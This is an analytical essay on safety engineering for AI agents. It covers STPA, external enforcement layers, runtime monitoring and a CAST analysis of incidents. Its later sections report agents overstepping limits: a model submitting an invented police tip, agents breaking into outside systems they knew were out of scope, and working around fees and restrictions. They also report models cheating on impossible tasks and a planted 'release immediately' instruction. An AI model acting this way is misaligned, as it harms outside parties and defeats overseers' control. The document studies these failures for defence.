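Some faults between agents can be found before anyone runs the system. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow in which one agent analysed material and another checked it and always sent it back. Each step was well formed, but the loop had no exit, and a run that should have cost no more than $50 cost $47,000. The paper's tool, APSIS, converts a workflow's code into a graph of steps, connections and shared data, and searches the graph for known kinds of fault. Chen, Li and colleagues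 collected 783 such faults from public reports. About three quarters could not be found from the connections alone because they depended on how a step behaves, for example when two agents write to the same place and one result overwrites the other.

APSIS found 84% of the faults in a set of 135 faulty workflows, and 91% of its warnings were correct. It also found 36 previously unknown faults in real workflows. The researchers counted only faults that are visible in the workflow's design, so the 84% is not a detection rate for harm in general. The finance department's restore job is not part of the clean-up workflow, so searching that workflow's graph would not find it.

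Someone therefore has to add the surrounding organisation to the model. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) combines STPA with participatory mapping, starting from public registers of algorithms. People outside the development team may know of uses and dependencies that the developers do not, so involving the right people would help with omissions like the restore job.

A second team can also challenge the first team's analysis. In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) set up an exercise in which one person supervised a group of surveillance drones through an AI agent. The defenders used STPA-Sec, a version of STPA that looks for deliberate attacks as well as accidents. The attackers, who had incomplete knowledge of the system, used a modified form of STPA-Sec. Both teams identified the same four losses, but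 the defenders missed one hazard, that a drone could become uncontrollable. The attackers devised 21 attacks, 11 of which the defenders had not anticipated. Ten of the 21 were judged at least partly successful.

The defenders had done a full analysis, and the attackers still added to it with less information. The figures don't measure how many accidental hazards STPA misses, because the attackers were trying to find what the defenders had overlooked. Attackers don't look for side effects, so a company that wants its analysis of side effects challenged in the same way would have to assign people to do it.

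## Enforcing safety constraints outside the agent

An identified hazard can still occur if the only safeguard is an instruction to the agent. The agent may lose the instruction from its working context, and more careful reasoning cannot help it avoid a harm that its model leaves out. Engineers can instead enforce the limit in a part of the system that the agent cannot change. Under requirement R-3, for example, the file store rejects any backup period that ends before the next restore run, whatever the agent's reasons for requesting it, so the agent needs no information about the restore job.

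This works only if someone turns the finding into a rule that a program can check, such as a comparison of two dates, because the store cannot determine whether a person still needs the data.

### A calendar agent that reveals a medical appointment

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) works through this translation for an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent has three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. A user adds an "STD treatment appointment" at noon the next day. The agent finds a work meeting with Bob at the same time and offers to move it to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then notifies colleagues in an email that reveals the appointment. This happens without an attacker or a faulty tool, and the agent does resolve the clash.

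A second language model could screen outgoing emails. Doshi and colleagues object that developers would still have to anticipate this kind of leak, and that the screening model might not infer from the appointment's title that it is sensitive. The model might also block harmless emails. Where even a rare leak is unacceptable, as with medical records, they would prefer a less capable agent that is guaranteed not to leak.

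They adapt STPA to find out what to guarantee. They derive losses from people's values, as in step 1, decide which losses are important enough to address, and write requirements for those. They then restate each requirement in terms of tools and data.

| | For the user | For other attendees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value | Privacy | Timely communication |
| Loss | Private information leaks | News of a change arrives late |
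| Requirement | REQ1: Notification emails contain only essential event details, and no private information unless the user explicitly authorises it | REQ2: The agent promptly notifies all other attendees when it updates an event |
| Specification | SPEC1: Event details are private from anyone not attending, anything derived from them is at least as private, and no email contains data that is private from its recipient | SPEC2: An email to every attendee directly follows each update |

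SPEC1 is an information-flow rule, which restricts where data can go, and SPEC2 is a rule about the order of actions. Bob is not attending the appointment, so SPEC1 stops its title from going to him, whatever the appointment is for. A program can check this against the attendance list, so neither the program nor the agent needs to understand that the title could embarrass the user.

The clause about derived information is harder to apply. If an email draws on events e₁ to eₙ, and A(e) is the set of people attending event e, the people who may receive it are

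A(e₁) ∩ A(e₂) ∩ … ∩ A(eₙ)

The agent chose 3 p.m. after reading the calendar, including the appointment. On a strict reading, the new time therefore derives from both events, and only the user attends both, so SPEC1 would forbid the email to Bob that SPEC2 requires. The most conservative policy that Doshi and colleagues mention, a ban on sending email after listing events, would also block that email. Their more flexible option removes unrelated events from the agent's context before it writes the email. The appointment's title then cannot leak, but Bob still learns that the user is no longer free at noon, and designers have to decide whether that is acceptable.

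Doshi and colleagues also mention risks that neither specification covers, such as moving a high-priority meeting or deleting a critical event. A table of unsafe control actions would help here, but their version of the analysis doesn't have one. With three tools and four types of unsafe action, the table would cover only 12 combinations, including the agent changing an event when it should not.

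### Four tiers of enforcement and the labels they need

In this design, a program outside the agent intercepts each tool call and checks it before it runs. The rules fall into four tiers.

| Tier | What the program does | In the calendar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block | Refuses the action | Private data must not go into an email |
| Require | Insists on the action | After each update, the agent must email each attendee once |
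| Allow | Lets the action through without asking the user | The first email to each attendee after an update |
| Confirm | Asks the user | The agent wants to include private information in an email |

Blocking is the easiest of these to enforce by interception. The program can refuse all other commands until the agent has sent the required emails, but this doesn't make the agent send them. If the agent stops after moving the meeting, Bob will turn up at noon. To prevent this, the program would have to send a standard message itself or alert the user.

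Confirmation depends on people reading the requests, and they tend to stop when there are too many. Doshi and colleagues therefore reserve it for ambiguous or high-stakes actions. For instance, they suggest asking about emails to outsiders but not about internal ones. But the leak in their example goes to coworkers, so internal emails would still need the block on private data.

The program also needs information about which data is private and what each tool can do. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets tool providers describe their tools' behaviour in optional annotations. Doshi and colleagues propose three compulsory labels: what the tool can do (such as read, write or execute), whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is verified or untrusted. A label can also be "unsure", which could trigger a request for confirmation.

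*Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) says that MCP's existing annotations cover matters such as whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it. In March 2026, the post listed trust and sensitivity labels as a draft proposal. GitHub and OpenAI wrote the proposal together after running into gaps when using MCP in production.

### What the Alloy check established

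Doshi and colleagues checked their design in Alloy, a formal logic language with a program that searches for counterexamples. Their model contains tools, execution steps and labelled messages. They defined a leak as private data reaching an unauthorised tool, and the program examined every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found sequences that sent private data out in an email when the rules were absent, but found no leaks when they were applied. The rules still allowed harmless sequences, such as creating an event, moving it and emailing the participants. This matters because rules that blocked everything would also pass a search for leaks.

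The result shows that the rules work in the model for sequences within the length limit, but Doshi and colleagues make the broader claim that violations "cannot occur" with the given tools. The search would miss a leak that needs a longer sequence, and an appointment wrongly labelled as public could reach Bob without counting as a leak. The check used no language model or real calendar, and Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would intercept real tool calls.

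Other researchers have since built systems that enforce similar rules. In *SPA* (2026), text that a language model produces inherits the confidentiality limits of its inputs, much as SPEC1 requires. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, records what the command does to files and the network, and keeps the changes only if the policy permits them, so it does not rely on a tool's description of itself. It blocked every attack within its scope in two sets of coding tasks, but that scope excludes attacks that break no rule about how data moves. People also still have to label the sensitive files.

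### Limits on the order and number of actions

Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, focus on the order and frequency of actions. They put a trusted layer between the language model and its tools and track the work with a Petri net. A Petri net consists of places that hold marks and actions that remove marks from some places and add them to others. An action can happen only if the places it takes marks from hold enough of them.

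Their example is an agent that writes a software patch, runs tests and a security scan, obtains human approval and releases the patch. Each approval adds a mark to a place, and each release uses one up. If there are no approvals at the start, then at any later time

unspent approvals = approvals given − releases started ≥ 0

The number of releases can therefore never exceed the number of approvals, no matter how the agent words its requests. An "approved" flag would not ensure this, because the agent could release twice on one approval. The mark can also carry a digital fingerprint of the approved patch, so the agent cannot use the approval for a different patch.

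The layer cannot block some events, such as a test result or an incident that freezes all releases, so it must also block any action after which such events alone could lead to a forbidden state. When Gu and Zhu calculated which actions this left, they found a flaw in the release process. Once a release had started, it went live automatically, even if an incident froze releases in the meantime, so the only safe policy was never to release anything. They fixed this by adding a separate "publish" step that the layer could block. The AI company in the study by Carlucci and colleagues had a similar problem with stop orders that arrived after the harmful output. Calculating the allowed actions in this way can reveal such problems before anyone runs the system.

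Gu and Zhu tested the layer in simulation, with a script in place of the language model. The script followed the workflow but sometimes proposed a step too early. It also followed a planted instruction to release immediately, with a probability that they varied from 0 to 0.5. Over 10,000 runs at each probability, the layer allowed no unauthorised releases and the script completed every task. The layer also refused about 1.5 legitimate steps per run because the script proposed them too early. For comparison, they simulated a filter that checked only for planted instructions. Even with no such instructions, about 15% of its runs ended in an unauthorised release, because the script sometimes tried to release before it had approval.

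No unauthorised releases occurred because the net is designed so that a release cannot happen without approval. In the simulation, the script still finished after refusals, but a real language model might give up after one. The guarantee holds in a running system only under certain conditions, and Gu and Zhu give an example of how each condition can fail.

| Condition | How it can fail |
| --- | --- |
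| The net starts in the same state as the real system | It starts with an approval that nobody gave |
| The layer interprets each action correctly | It mistakes a command to delete the live database for one to delete the staging copy |
| The forbidden states cover everything unsafe | Nobody included a leak of login credentials |
| Every consequential action goes through the layer | The agent calls the release service directly from a command line |
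| The layer learns of every relevant outside event | An incident freezes releases, but nobody reports it to the layer |

Even if all of these hold, a permitted action can carry harmful content. Gu and Zhu state that the net does not determine whether an approved patch contains a backdoor, or whether an attacker chose the recipient of a message. They leave this to tests, human review and a separate check of each command's details, but they do not analyse that check. For the calendar agent, a Petri net could ensure that Bob receives exactly one email after each update, but it would not stop that email from revealing the appointment.

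### Monitoring the assumptions after deployment

A rule can also stop working because its environment changes, as R-2 would if the finance department introduced an annual job. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) proposes monitoring the assumptions on which a safety design depends. Leveson defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that an assumption has failed or is becoming dangerously weak.

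Companies have often looked for indicators that suit a whole industry, such as maintenance backlogs. Leveson gives the example of leaks in chemical plants, which she argues would not have revealed the growing risk before the major accidents of recent decades. She proposes deriving indicators from the hazard analysis of the particular system instead. Analysts select assumptions by asking whether each could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, rather than by estimating a probability, which is often impossible for new technology.

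Her main example is TCAS, a device that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and tells them whether to climb or descend. Its designers based the requirements on a density of at most 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, which they expected to hold for 20 years. They also assumed that every aircraft has a working transponder, the radio device that reports the aircraft's position in response to a signal. TCAS does not display aircraft without one, so its process model leaves out any aircraft that breaks this assumption.

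The 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, shows what happens when nobody monitors such assumptions. The safety design assumed that two air traffic controllers would be on duty, that pilots would follow TCAS if it contradicted the controller, and that airlines trained them to do so. But night shifts had run with one controller for some time, nobody had checked whether pilots were following TCAS, and the airline involved had long failed to provide the training.

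Leveson distinguishes several responses to an assumption that might fail. Shaping actions, such as an interlock that forces two events into the right order, are built into the design to keep the assumption true. Hedging actions prepare for its failure. Signposts are expected changes, such as new construction, that trigger a planned review. Assumption checking looks for changes that nobody planned. Each indicator should specify the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what to do if it no longer holds. The following entries apply this to the file store and the calendar.

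| Assumption | Check | When | Action if it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No job waits longer than a quarter between runs | Compare the schedule with the time the store keeps deleted folders | Whenever someone adds or changes a job | Keep the folders longer |
| The agent's list of needed folders is complete | Compare it with the folders that jobs actually open | After each quarterly run | Suspend deletions and correct the list |
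| People on an event's attendance list may see its details | Look for mailing lists among the attendees | Before each email | Ask the user |
| Users read requests for confirmation | Include some test requests that they should reject | Monthly | Reduce the number of requests |

Leveson recommends preparing the response to warnings in advance and, if necessary, making people outside the project responsible for it, because managers under pressure tend to explain warnings away. In 1984, a gas release at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, became one of the worst industrial accidents in history. An audit two years earlier had recorded most of the dangerous practices, but nobody corrected them. When the plant switched off the refrigeration for a reactive chemical, someone also raised the temperature alarm's threshold, which removed the early warning.

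Evidence that such a programme works is limited. Leveson describes a trial at a drinking-water plant in which analysts used a related method to identify 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the plant. Managers adopted 14. The trial shows that analysts can find signs that managers consider useful, but not whether those signs give warning before an accident. To answer doubts about cost, Leveson points to an early version of her approach that identified 250 risks for the Space Shuttle programme, most of which needed no continuous monitoring. Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia, NASA had been collecting 600 measurements each month, none of which helped to predict the loss.

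When an assumption fails, engineers also have to find the parts of the system that relied on it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a tool with a machine-checkable map from each of its safety principles to the code that enforces it. A similar map for the file store would link the annual job to the line of code that sets how long to keep deleted folders.

### The warehouse robots' runtime supervisor

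The supervisor that Negri proposes for Amazon's warehouse robots automates part of this monitoring. In the original design, a robot either carries on as normal or makes an emergency stop. One part of the supervisor checks for unfamiliar inputs, falling accuracy, delays and weak sensor signals. Another predicts how the situation might develop, and a third chooses a response, such as changing mode, slowing down or stopping.

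The main assumption is that the robot's surroundings still resemble its training data. If the supervisor detects that they don't, it must reduce the robot's speed to 0.5 metres per second within two seconds. A robot at top speed can travel up to 4 metres in that time, so this protects against gradual changes such as new lighting, but a person stepping into the robot's path still requires an immediate stop. The supervisor must also receive an acknowledgement of each safety command within 10 milliseconds, or resend the command up to three times. If a safety indicator worsens by more than 5%, staff must investigate within 24 hours.

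Slowing down is useful because it can prevent harm before anyone has worked out what is wrong. The supervisor only has to detect that an image is unusual, without recognising the yellow safety vest in it. But the baseline network misclassified people in vests with high confidence, so the supervisor needs a test for unfamiliar images that does not depend on the network's confidence. One of its live indicators, the proportion of hazards that the robot detects, also requires information about the hazards it missed. During normal operation, staff would have to estimate that proportion from independent observations, such as a sample of video that people have checked. The supervisor is still a proposal and has not been tried in a warehouse.

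### Where enforcement breaks

A program outside the agent can enforce only rules that someone has written. Suppose the calendar agent moves the meeting to 3 p.m., when Bob has to collect his child from school. The agent emails Bob immediately and reveals nothing private, so it satisfies both specifications, but Bob now has a conflict that neither the agent nor the designers considered. Gu and Zhu's proof has the same limitation, since it holds only if the forbidden states cover everything unsafe.

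Wrong labels cause a different failure, in which the program applies a correct rule to false information. In-house developers can probably label their own tools accurately, but a company that lets agents choose tools from an open market has less reason to trust the labels. Doshi and colleagues suggest using only trusted vendors or requiring certification. *ActGov* (2026) doesn't let the language model make security decisions, but it uses a model to fill in some of the facts, such as where a value in a command came from. If the model gets one wrong, the program may permit an action that the policy was meant to forbid. An "unsure" label helps only if the person or model assigning it recognises the uncertainty.

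Harm can also build up over many permitted actions. Some systems can track data through several steps. If an agent copies a confidential inventory into a harmless report, the system built by Sistla and colleagues transfers the "sensitive" label to the report and blocks its upload, although it allowed an identical command before the copy. But suppose the calendar user has treatment every Tuesday for six weeks, and each week Bob receives a properly worded email moving their noon meeting. Although no single email breaks the rule, by the sixth Bob can infer that the user has a regular appointment. A Petri net could limit the number of changes, but only if someone had anticipated the need to count them.

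Stricter rules make the agent less useful. Sistla and colleagues treat any file that a script writes after reading a sensitive one as potentially sensitive, even if the contents are unrelated. This avoids missing a leak but causes false alarms. Their system stopped 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. A person then has to review each stopped run, or the agent has to find another way to do its work.

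However, a rule that forbids more actions can hinder the agent less. Gu and Zhu consider a release agent that can run its tests and security scan in either order. If it runs the tests first, it asks to release the patch prematurely 90% of the time until it runs the scan. Leaving the order free adds an average of 4.4 refusals per run. Requiring the scan first adds only 1.2, because the agent never reaches the state in which it keeps asking. This calculation requires an estimate of what the agent will propose, but an error in the estimate doesn't affect the safety guarantee, only the number of refusals.

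### Narrow agents and the demand for general ones

Doshi and colleagues focus on agents built for one task because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything. They argue that narrow agents can still be valuable to companies, for example by rescheduling meetings, and that some high-stakes settings may be unsuitable for any agent. The calendar agent is narrow enough that analysts can examine its three tools one by one and use the attendance list as a workable definition of who may see what.

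Sistla and colleagues describe a growing use of agents for long tasks in which they run arbitrary commands and programs. For such an agent, "run a command" is a single tool with no complete list of effects. They used the same policy for every task and changed only the labels on sensitive files, and their results suggest that some rules can still cover a wide range of work. This is practical for confidentiality, where the rule is much the same whatever the agent is doing. But a general policy can't determine whether someone still needs a folder, because that depends on the company.

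A company can also restrict a general agent separately for each task. *ActGov* starts from the minimum tool permissions a task requires and checks every action against further rules within that limit. Such limits could let the file-cleaning agent move folders to separate storage, as R-2 requires, but not delete them or change the backup period.

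## Analysing agent incidents after the fact

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is Leveson's method for analysing a loss or near miss that has already happened. It uses the same kind of control structure as STPA, but analysts start from known events and explain one path to harm instead of searching for all of them. The work has five parts:

- Analysts assemble the facts. They name the loss, the hazard and the violated safety constraint, and put the events in order without assigning blame.
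- They model the control structure as it was at the time.
- For each controller, they ask why its action seemed reasonable given what it knew. At Moerdijk, for instance, the operators added heat because the reactor seemed slow to start.
- They look for systemic causes, such as a shared assumption or a recent change that weakened several controls at once.
- They recommend changes and decide how to check that the changes work.

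An AI agent's action "seemed reasonable" if it followed from the agent's instructions and process model. Asking why it seemed reasonable is useful because the explanation "the model made a mistake" gives engineers nothing to change except the model.

### The false homicide tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed this in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The CAST analysis below is based on that disclosure and the press coverage, and does not come from Anthropic or the police.

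Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a tip form. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and added that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the perpetrator. The model also asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

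The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded. This makes the case closer to a near miss than a loss, although the police objected strongly to a company's software inventing a witness. The hazard is that a police tip system holds invented information that appears to come from a member of the public. The matching constraint is that a test must not send invented information to people who may act on it.

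| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 18 July | The model submits the tip |
| Late July | After OpenAI discloses a break-in by its own agents, Anthropic reviews its cybersecurity tests |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports three incidents in which its models got into outside systems |
| 9 September | Anthropic reports a fourth, along with a much wider search |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds the tip |
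| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report |

CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) also gives 7 October as the date Anthropic told the police. Anthropic's note gives 8 October, the day it met with the police.

### What each controller had to go on

| Controller | Action | Why it may have seemed reasonable |
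| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent | Submitted an invented tip | Its task was to produce examples, and its rules allowed forms |
| Staff who set up the test | Let the agent submit forms on live websites | They had already banned the actions that looked dangerous |
| Staff who reviewed transcripts | Started with cybersecurity tests | OpenAI's disclosure had just drawn attention to those |
| The police tip system | Held the tip back as spam | The tip was anonymous and had almost no detail |

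According to Anthropic, the model was apparently "only" producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. If so, its process model contained a page, a form and a task to demonstrate, but no detective who would receive the form. The reference to a description that did not exist fits this explanation.

This does not prove, however, that the model acted because it didn't know someone would read the tip. A model trained on so much text has almost certainly encountered police tip lines, and it wrote the tip as if someone would read it. It may therefore have been able to represent the reader but not used that information to choose its action. Anthropic says its view may change with further analysis. One way to find out would be to repeat the run with an added sentence saying that a detective reads every submission. If the model then stopped, the missing fact would be the likely cause.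 If it carried on, the flaw would be in how it chooses actions.

The instructions had a weakness in either case, because a ban on submitting "anything destructive" is defined by effects and so depends on the agent's own model of them. The agent can recognise a purchase on the page, but if it treats the tip as sample text, it has no reason to class it as destructive.

The agent and its supervisors also lacked feedback from the people affected, partly because two safeguards worked. The spam mark kept the tip away from detectives, who might otherwise have noticed something odd. The empty contact fields were consistent with the rule against entering personal data, but they left the police with no way to reply. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes another case from Anthropic's report, in which the operator of a link-shortening service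 contacted the company about its models' behaviour. The police could not have contacted Anthropic even if they had read the tip, because nothing in it pointed to the company.

### Why it took 81 days

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police, which it says it did as soon as it had completed its technical review. A rule requiring early notice to affected parties could shorten only the nine days between detection and reporting.

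The 72 days were largely due to the order in which Anthropic searched. According to Rijo, it began with cybersecurity tests in which internet access should have been off. It next added runs where access was intended, but looked first for incidents as severe as the ones it already knew about. It then looked for less severe cases in which a model had interacted with real websites in unintended ways.

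Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged and found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. Even if the Haiku run was among the 481 million, the scan could have missed it while working as designed.

A real-time classifier described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* has a similar focus. It blocks attempts to escape a test environment or probe it aggressively, and it reacts to unexpected internet access. The Haiku run involved none of these, because the agent was supposed to be on the web and only filled in a form. On this reading, the systemic cause is that both the instructions and the searches treated harm mainly as forbidden access or obvious damage, rather than starting from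 who would receive what the agent sent.

### Changes to the system

Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This remedy works even if nobody anticipated police tip forms, but it rules out tests on real websites.

If access returns, Anthropic could reverse the default for forms so that a program outside the agent blocks submissions to any site that hasn't agreed to take part. Those submissions could go to a copy of the page instead. The agent's web traffic could also include a contact address so that site owners could complain. Reviewers could randomly sample ordinary runs and list everyone who received something from the agent, whether or not the run looks suspicious.

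Anthropic has also built tooling that blocked all the cases in its report when the company tested it on them. This is a reasonable first check, but the developers already knew those cases, so it does not show how the tooling would handle kinds of case they had not foreseen.

### When the agent knows about the limit

Most of the behaviour in Anthropic's report has a different explanation, which the company calls "persistence". The model cannot finish its task as given, so it works around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, got around a fee for querying a state agency's database, whereas Haiku faced no such obstacle.

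In the largest case of this kind, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part and that an independent investigation found they "knew hacking Hugging Face was out of scope". Telling these agents about the limit again would therefore add nothing to their process model.

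Other cases began with a wrong belief. In four incidents, instructions from Anthropic or its evaluation partner described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. To test whether correcting the belief would be enough to stop the model, Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. Google's Gemini, by contrast, stopped in all three of its intrusions once it recognised that the target was real.

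| Case | Information the agent had | What it did | Where a remedy should act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5 and the police form | Rules that did not forbid forms | Submitted the tip | Missing information; a block on submissions |
| Gemini in a security test | Signs, after it got in, that the target was real | Stopped | Earlier information; isolation |
| Mythos 5 with the edited transcript | Clearer signs that the setting was real | Went on | Choice of action; isolation |
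| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | The target was out of scope | Went on | Choice of action; isolation |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A command for aborting the task | Tried to abort, then tried to give up seven more times | The abort command, which a misconfiguration had disabled |

Isolation appears in several rows because it works regardless of what the agent knows. The other remedies each suit particular failures. Better feedback could have helped Gemini sooner, but the Mythos test suggests that some agents need different training or an acceptable way to stop. An observer who saw only the intrusion in the Opus case might wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored its limits, when it had issued the right command and the test system had not carried it out.

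Impossible tasks may encourage persistence. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the OpenAI evaluation, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents also work longer on unsolved tasks, which gives them more time to find the board, so the ratio does not isolate the effect of impossibility. ImpossibleBench, a test that Bouke cites, provides more direct evidence that letting agents flag a task for a person reduces cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks with contradictory requirements, but on 9% when it had that option.

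When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately enabled internet access. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that the task had no solution. Engineers would have to correct the prompt and address how the agent responds when it concludes that it cannot succeed.

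### Hazards that need two conditions

Real incidents rarely show which of several conditions mattered, because they all occur together. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, separated them in a simulation. Five models worked on legitimate tasks such as sorting email or migrating a dataset, and a permitted way to finish was always available. The researchers switched three factors on or off independently:

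- Pressure: the task is urgent.
- Degraded constraints: a summary replaces the agent's earlier context and leaves out what it must not do.
- Unsafe opportunity: a tool becomes available that would let the agent exceed its authority.

The experiment varied three factors with two settings each, giving eight conditions. Five models each ran six kinds of task five times in every condition, for a total of 1,200 runs. A program checked the simulated environment for unauthorised effects, so the results do not depend on the agents' reports. The rates below combine both levels of pressure, with 300 runs in each cell.

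| | No unsafe action available | Unsafe action available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constraints intact | 0% | 9.3% |
| Constraints degraded | 0% | 55.0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since an agent cannot take an unauthorised action that does not exist. The right-hand column is more informative, and there removing the constraints raised the rate by almost 46 percentage points. Pressure had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49.3% to 60.7% when both other conditions held, and one model did slightly better under pressure.

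The researchers then tried ten new kinds of task with all three factors present. The agents exceeded their authority in 62% of 250 runs, but in none when the constraints were restored and everything else stayed the same. Summarising the context was harmless when the summary kept the constraints, but the agents exceeded their authority in 87% of runs when it left them out. The 87% comes from the four tasks with the highest rates in the earlier set of ten, so it can't be compared directly with the 62% to show that summaries are more dangerous.

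Suppose an agent may prepare a production rollback, which returns a live service to an earlier version, but must wait for the release owner's approval before carrying it out. A summary preserves the goal and the available version but omits the need for approval, and the agent goes ahead. Tests of the summariser might show that the agent could still identify its task, and tests of the rollback tool would show that it worked. Neither would reveal the hazard, which exists only when the agent has both the incomplete summary and the tool. STPA is suited to such hazards because it considers each command together with its context.

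The experiment also contains both kinds of flaw. Of the 193 violations in its first 1,200 runs, 165 occurred after the summary had removed the constraints. The other 28 occurred with the constraints in view, so better summaries would not have prevented them. Ying and colleagues say that an unsafe opportunity alone does not produce substantial loss of control, but a 9.3% violation rate would be high for an agent that deletes email every day.

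Somebody had already written down every limit in the experiment. Restoring such a limit protects people even if the agent doesn't know why it exists. The Philadelphia test had no rule about forms to restore, so the result supports careful handling of known constraints but doesn't show how designers discover the missing ones.

### Why incidents and test rates are hard to compare

Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, according to Fortune (2026). Ying and colleagues report a rate of 55%. The two figures are compatible because Anthropic counted intrusions into outside systems in runs where Claude could have reached the internet, while Ying and colleagues offered an unsafe tool to agents whose constraints they had removed.

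Bouke examined 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations to see whether a common measure was possible. In his model, each attempt can end the run in one of three ways: the agent completes the task, stops safely or has an effect outside its permitted scope, which he calls an escape. Otherwise the agent continues until it runs out of attempts. These three endings compete, because an agent that has stopped can no longer escape.

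Let a be the chance that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt, and b the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. The chance of an escape at each attempt is then e = a × b. If the total chance h that a run ends at a given attempt stays constant, the chance of an escape within K attempts is

F(K) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of escaping and a 1% chance of finishing at each attempt, and keeps trying until it does one or the other. It escapes in about 9% of runs limited to 10 attempts and about 43% of runs limited to 100. If a benchmark reports only one of these figures, its result depends as much on its time limit as on the agent.

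An agent that often tries forbidden actions in a well-isolated system can also have the same escape rate, a × b, as a cautious agent in an open one. In one study Bouke cites, a model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three, so counting only its successes would make it look fairly safe.

Few sources record enough to separate these quantities. Incident reports usually begin with an effect, so they omit how many earlier attempts the system blocked. Nine of the 22 leave it unclear whether the agent could have completed its task within the rules. Among the evaluations, 79 do not distinguish running out of attempts from other failures, and only 20 record both safe stopping and violations as separate outcomes. None reports everything the model needs. Bouke's coding also involved judgement. A second reader agreed on whether the incident tasks were feasible in only 55%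 of cases, mostly because one of them inferred an answer from a report where the other marked it as unknown.

The Philadelphia tip became public after Bouke's search ended, and it would be hard to include. As Rijo points out, Anthropic's report does not give the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs with such behaviour, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate a rate. Bouke also defines escapes as effects outside the scope set by an operator or environment, and Anthropic's instructions had not excluded form submissions from that scope. An evaluation built on those instructions would have recorded the tip as a completed task.

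### What an earlier analysis could have found

An STPA team examining the web-page test in June would have had lists of the agent's actions and rules. How much of the CAST analysis could the team have produced from them?

| Finding | Within reach beforehand? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An invented form can mislead whoever receives it | Probably | Submitting is one of the few actions that leave something on another person's system |
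| The ban on "anything destructive" relies on the agent's judgement | Probably | Step 4 asks what information the agent has about the context |
| Recipients cannot trace a submission to Anthropic | Possibly | Somebody has to ask how an outsider would complain |
| A spam mark could hide the tip from everyone | Unlikely | It depends on how one website handles tips |
| Reviewers would check cybersecurity runs first | Unlikely | The order followed OpenAI's disclosure in July |

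The first two findings would have been enough to justify blocking submissions by default, and neither requires anyone to think of a murder inquiry. But saying that the analysis would "probably" have found the gap is generous, because that judgement is made with hindsight. The staff who wrote the rules had thought about submissions, since they banned destructive ones, and still left the gap. Even ten browser actions could produce 160 broad scenarios in Thomas's scheme. The row about forms stands out now because of the tip. In June, a team would also have had to consider accidental purchases, leaked passwords and overloaded websites, and if short of time it might have accepted the existing rule as adequate.

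A fairer test would give the original task and rules to several teams that had never heard of the case. The organisers would record how many teams proposed a limit on form submissions, how high they ranked it, and how many other limits they proposed. The number of other limits matters because a team that recommended banning almost everything would also have prevented the tip.

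## How many hazards the analysis finds and misses

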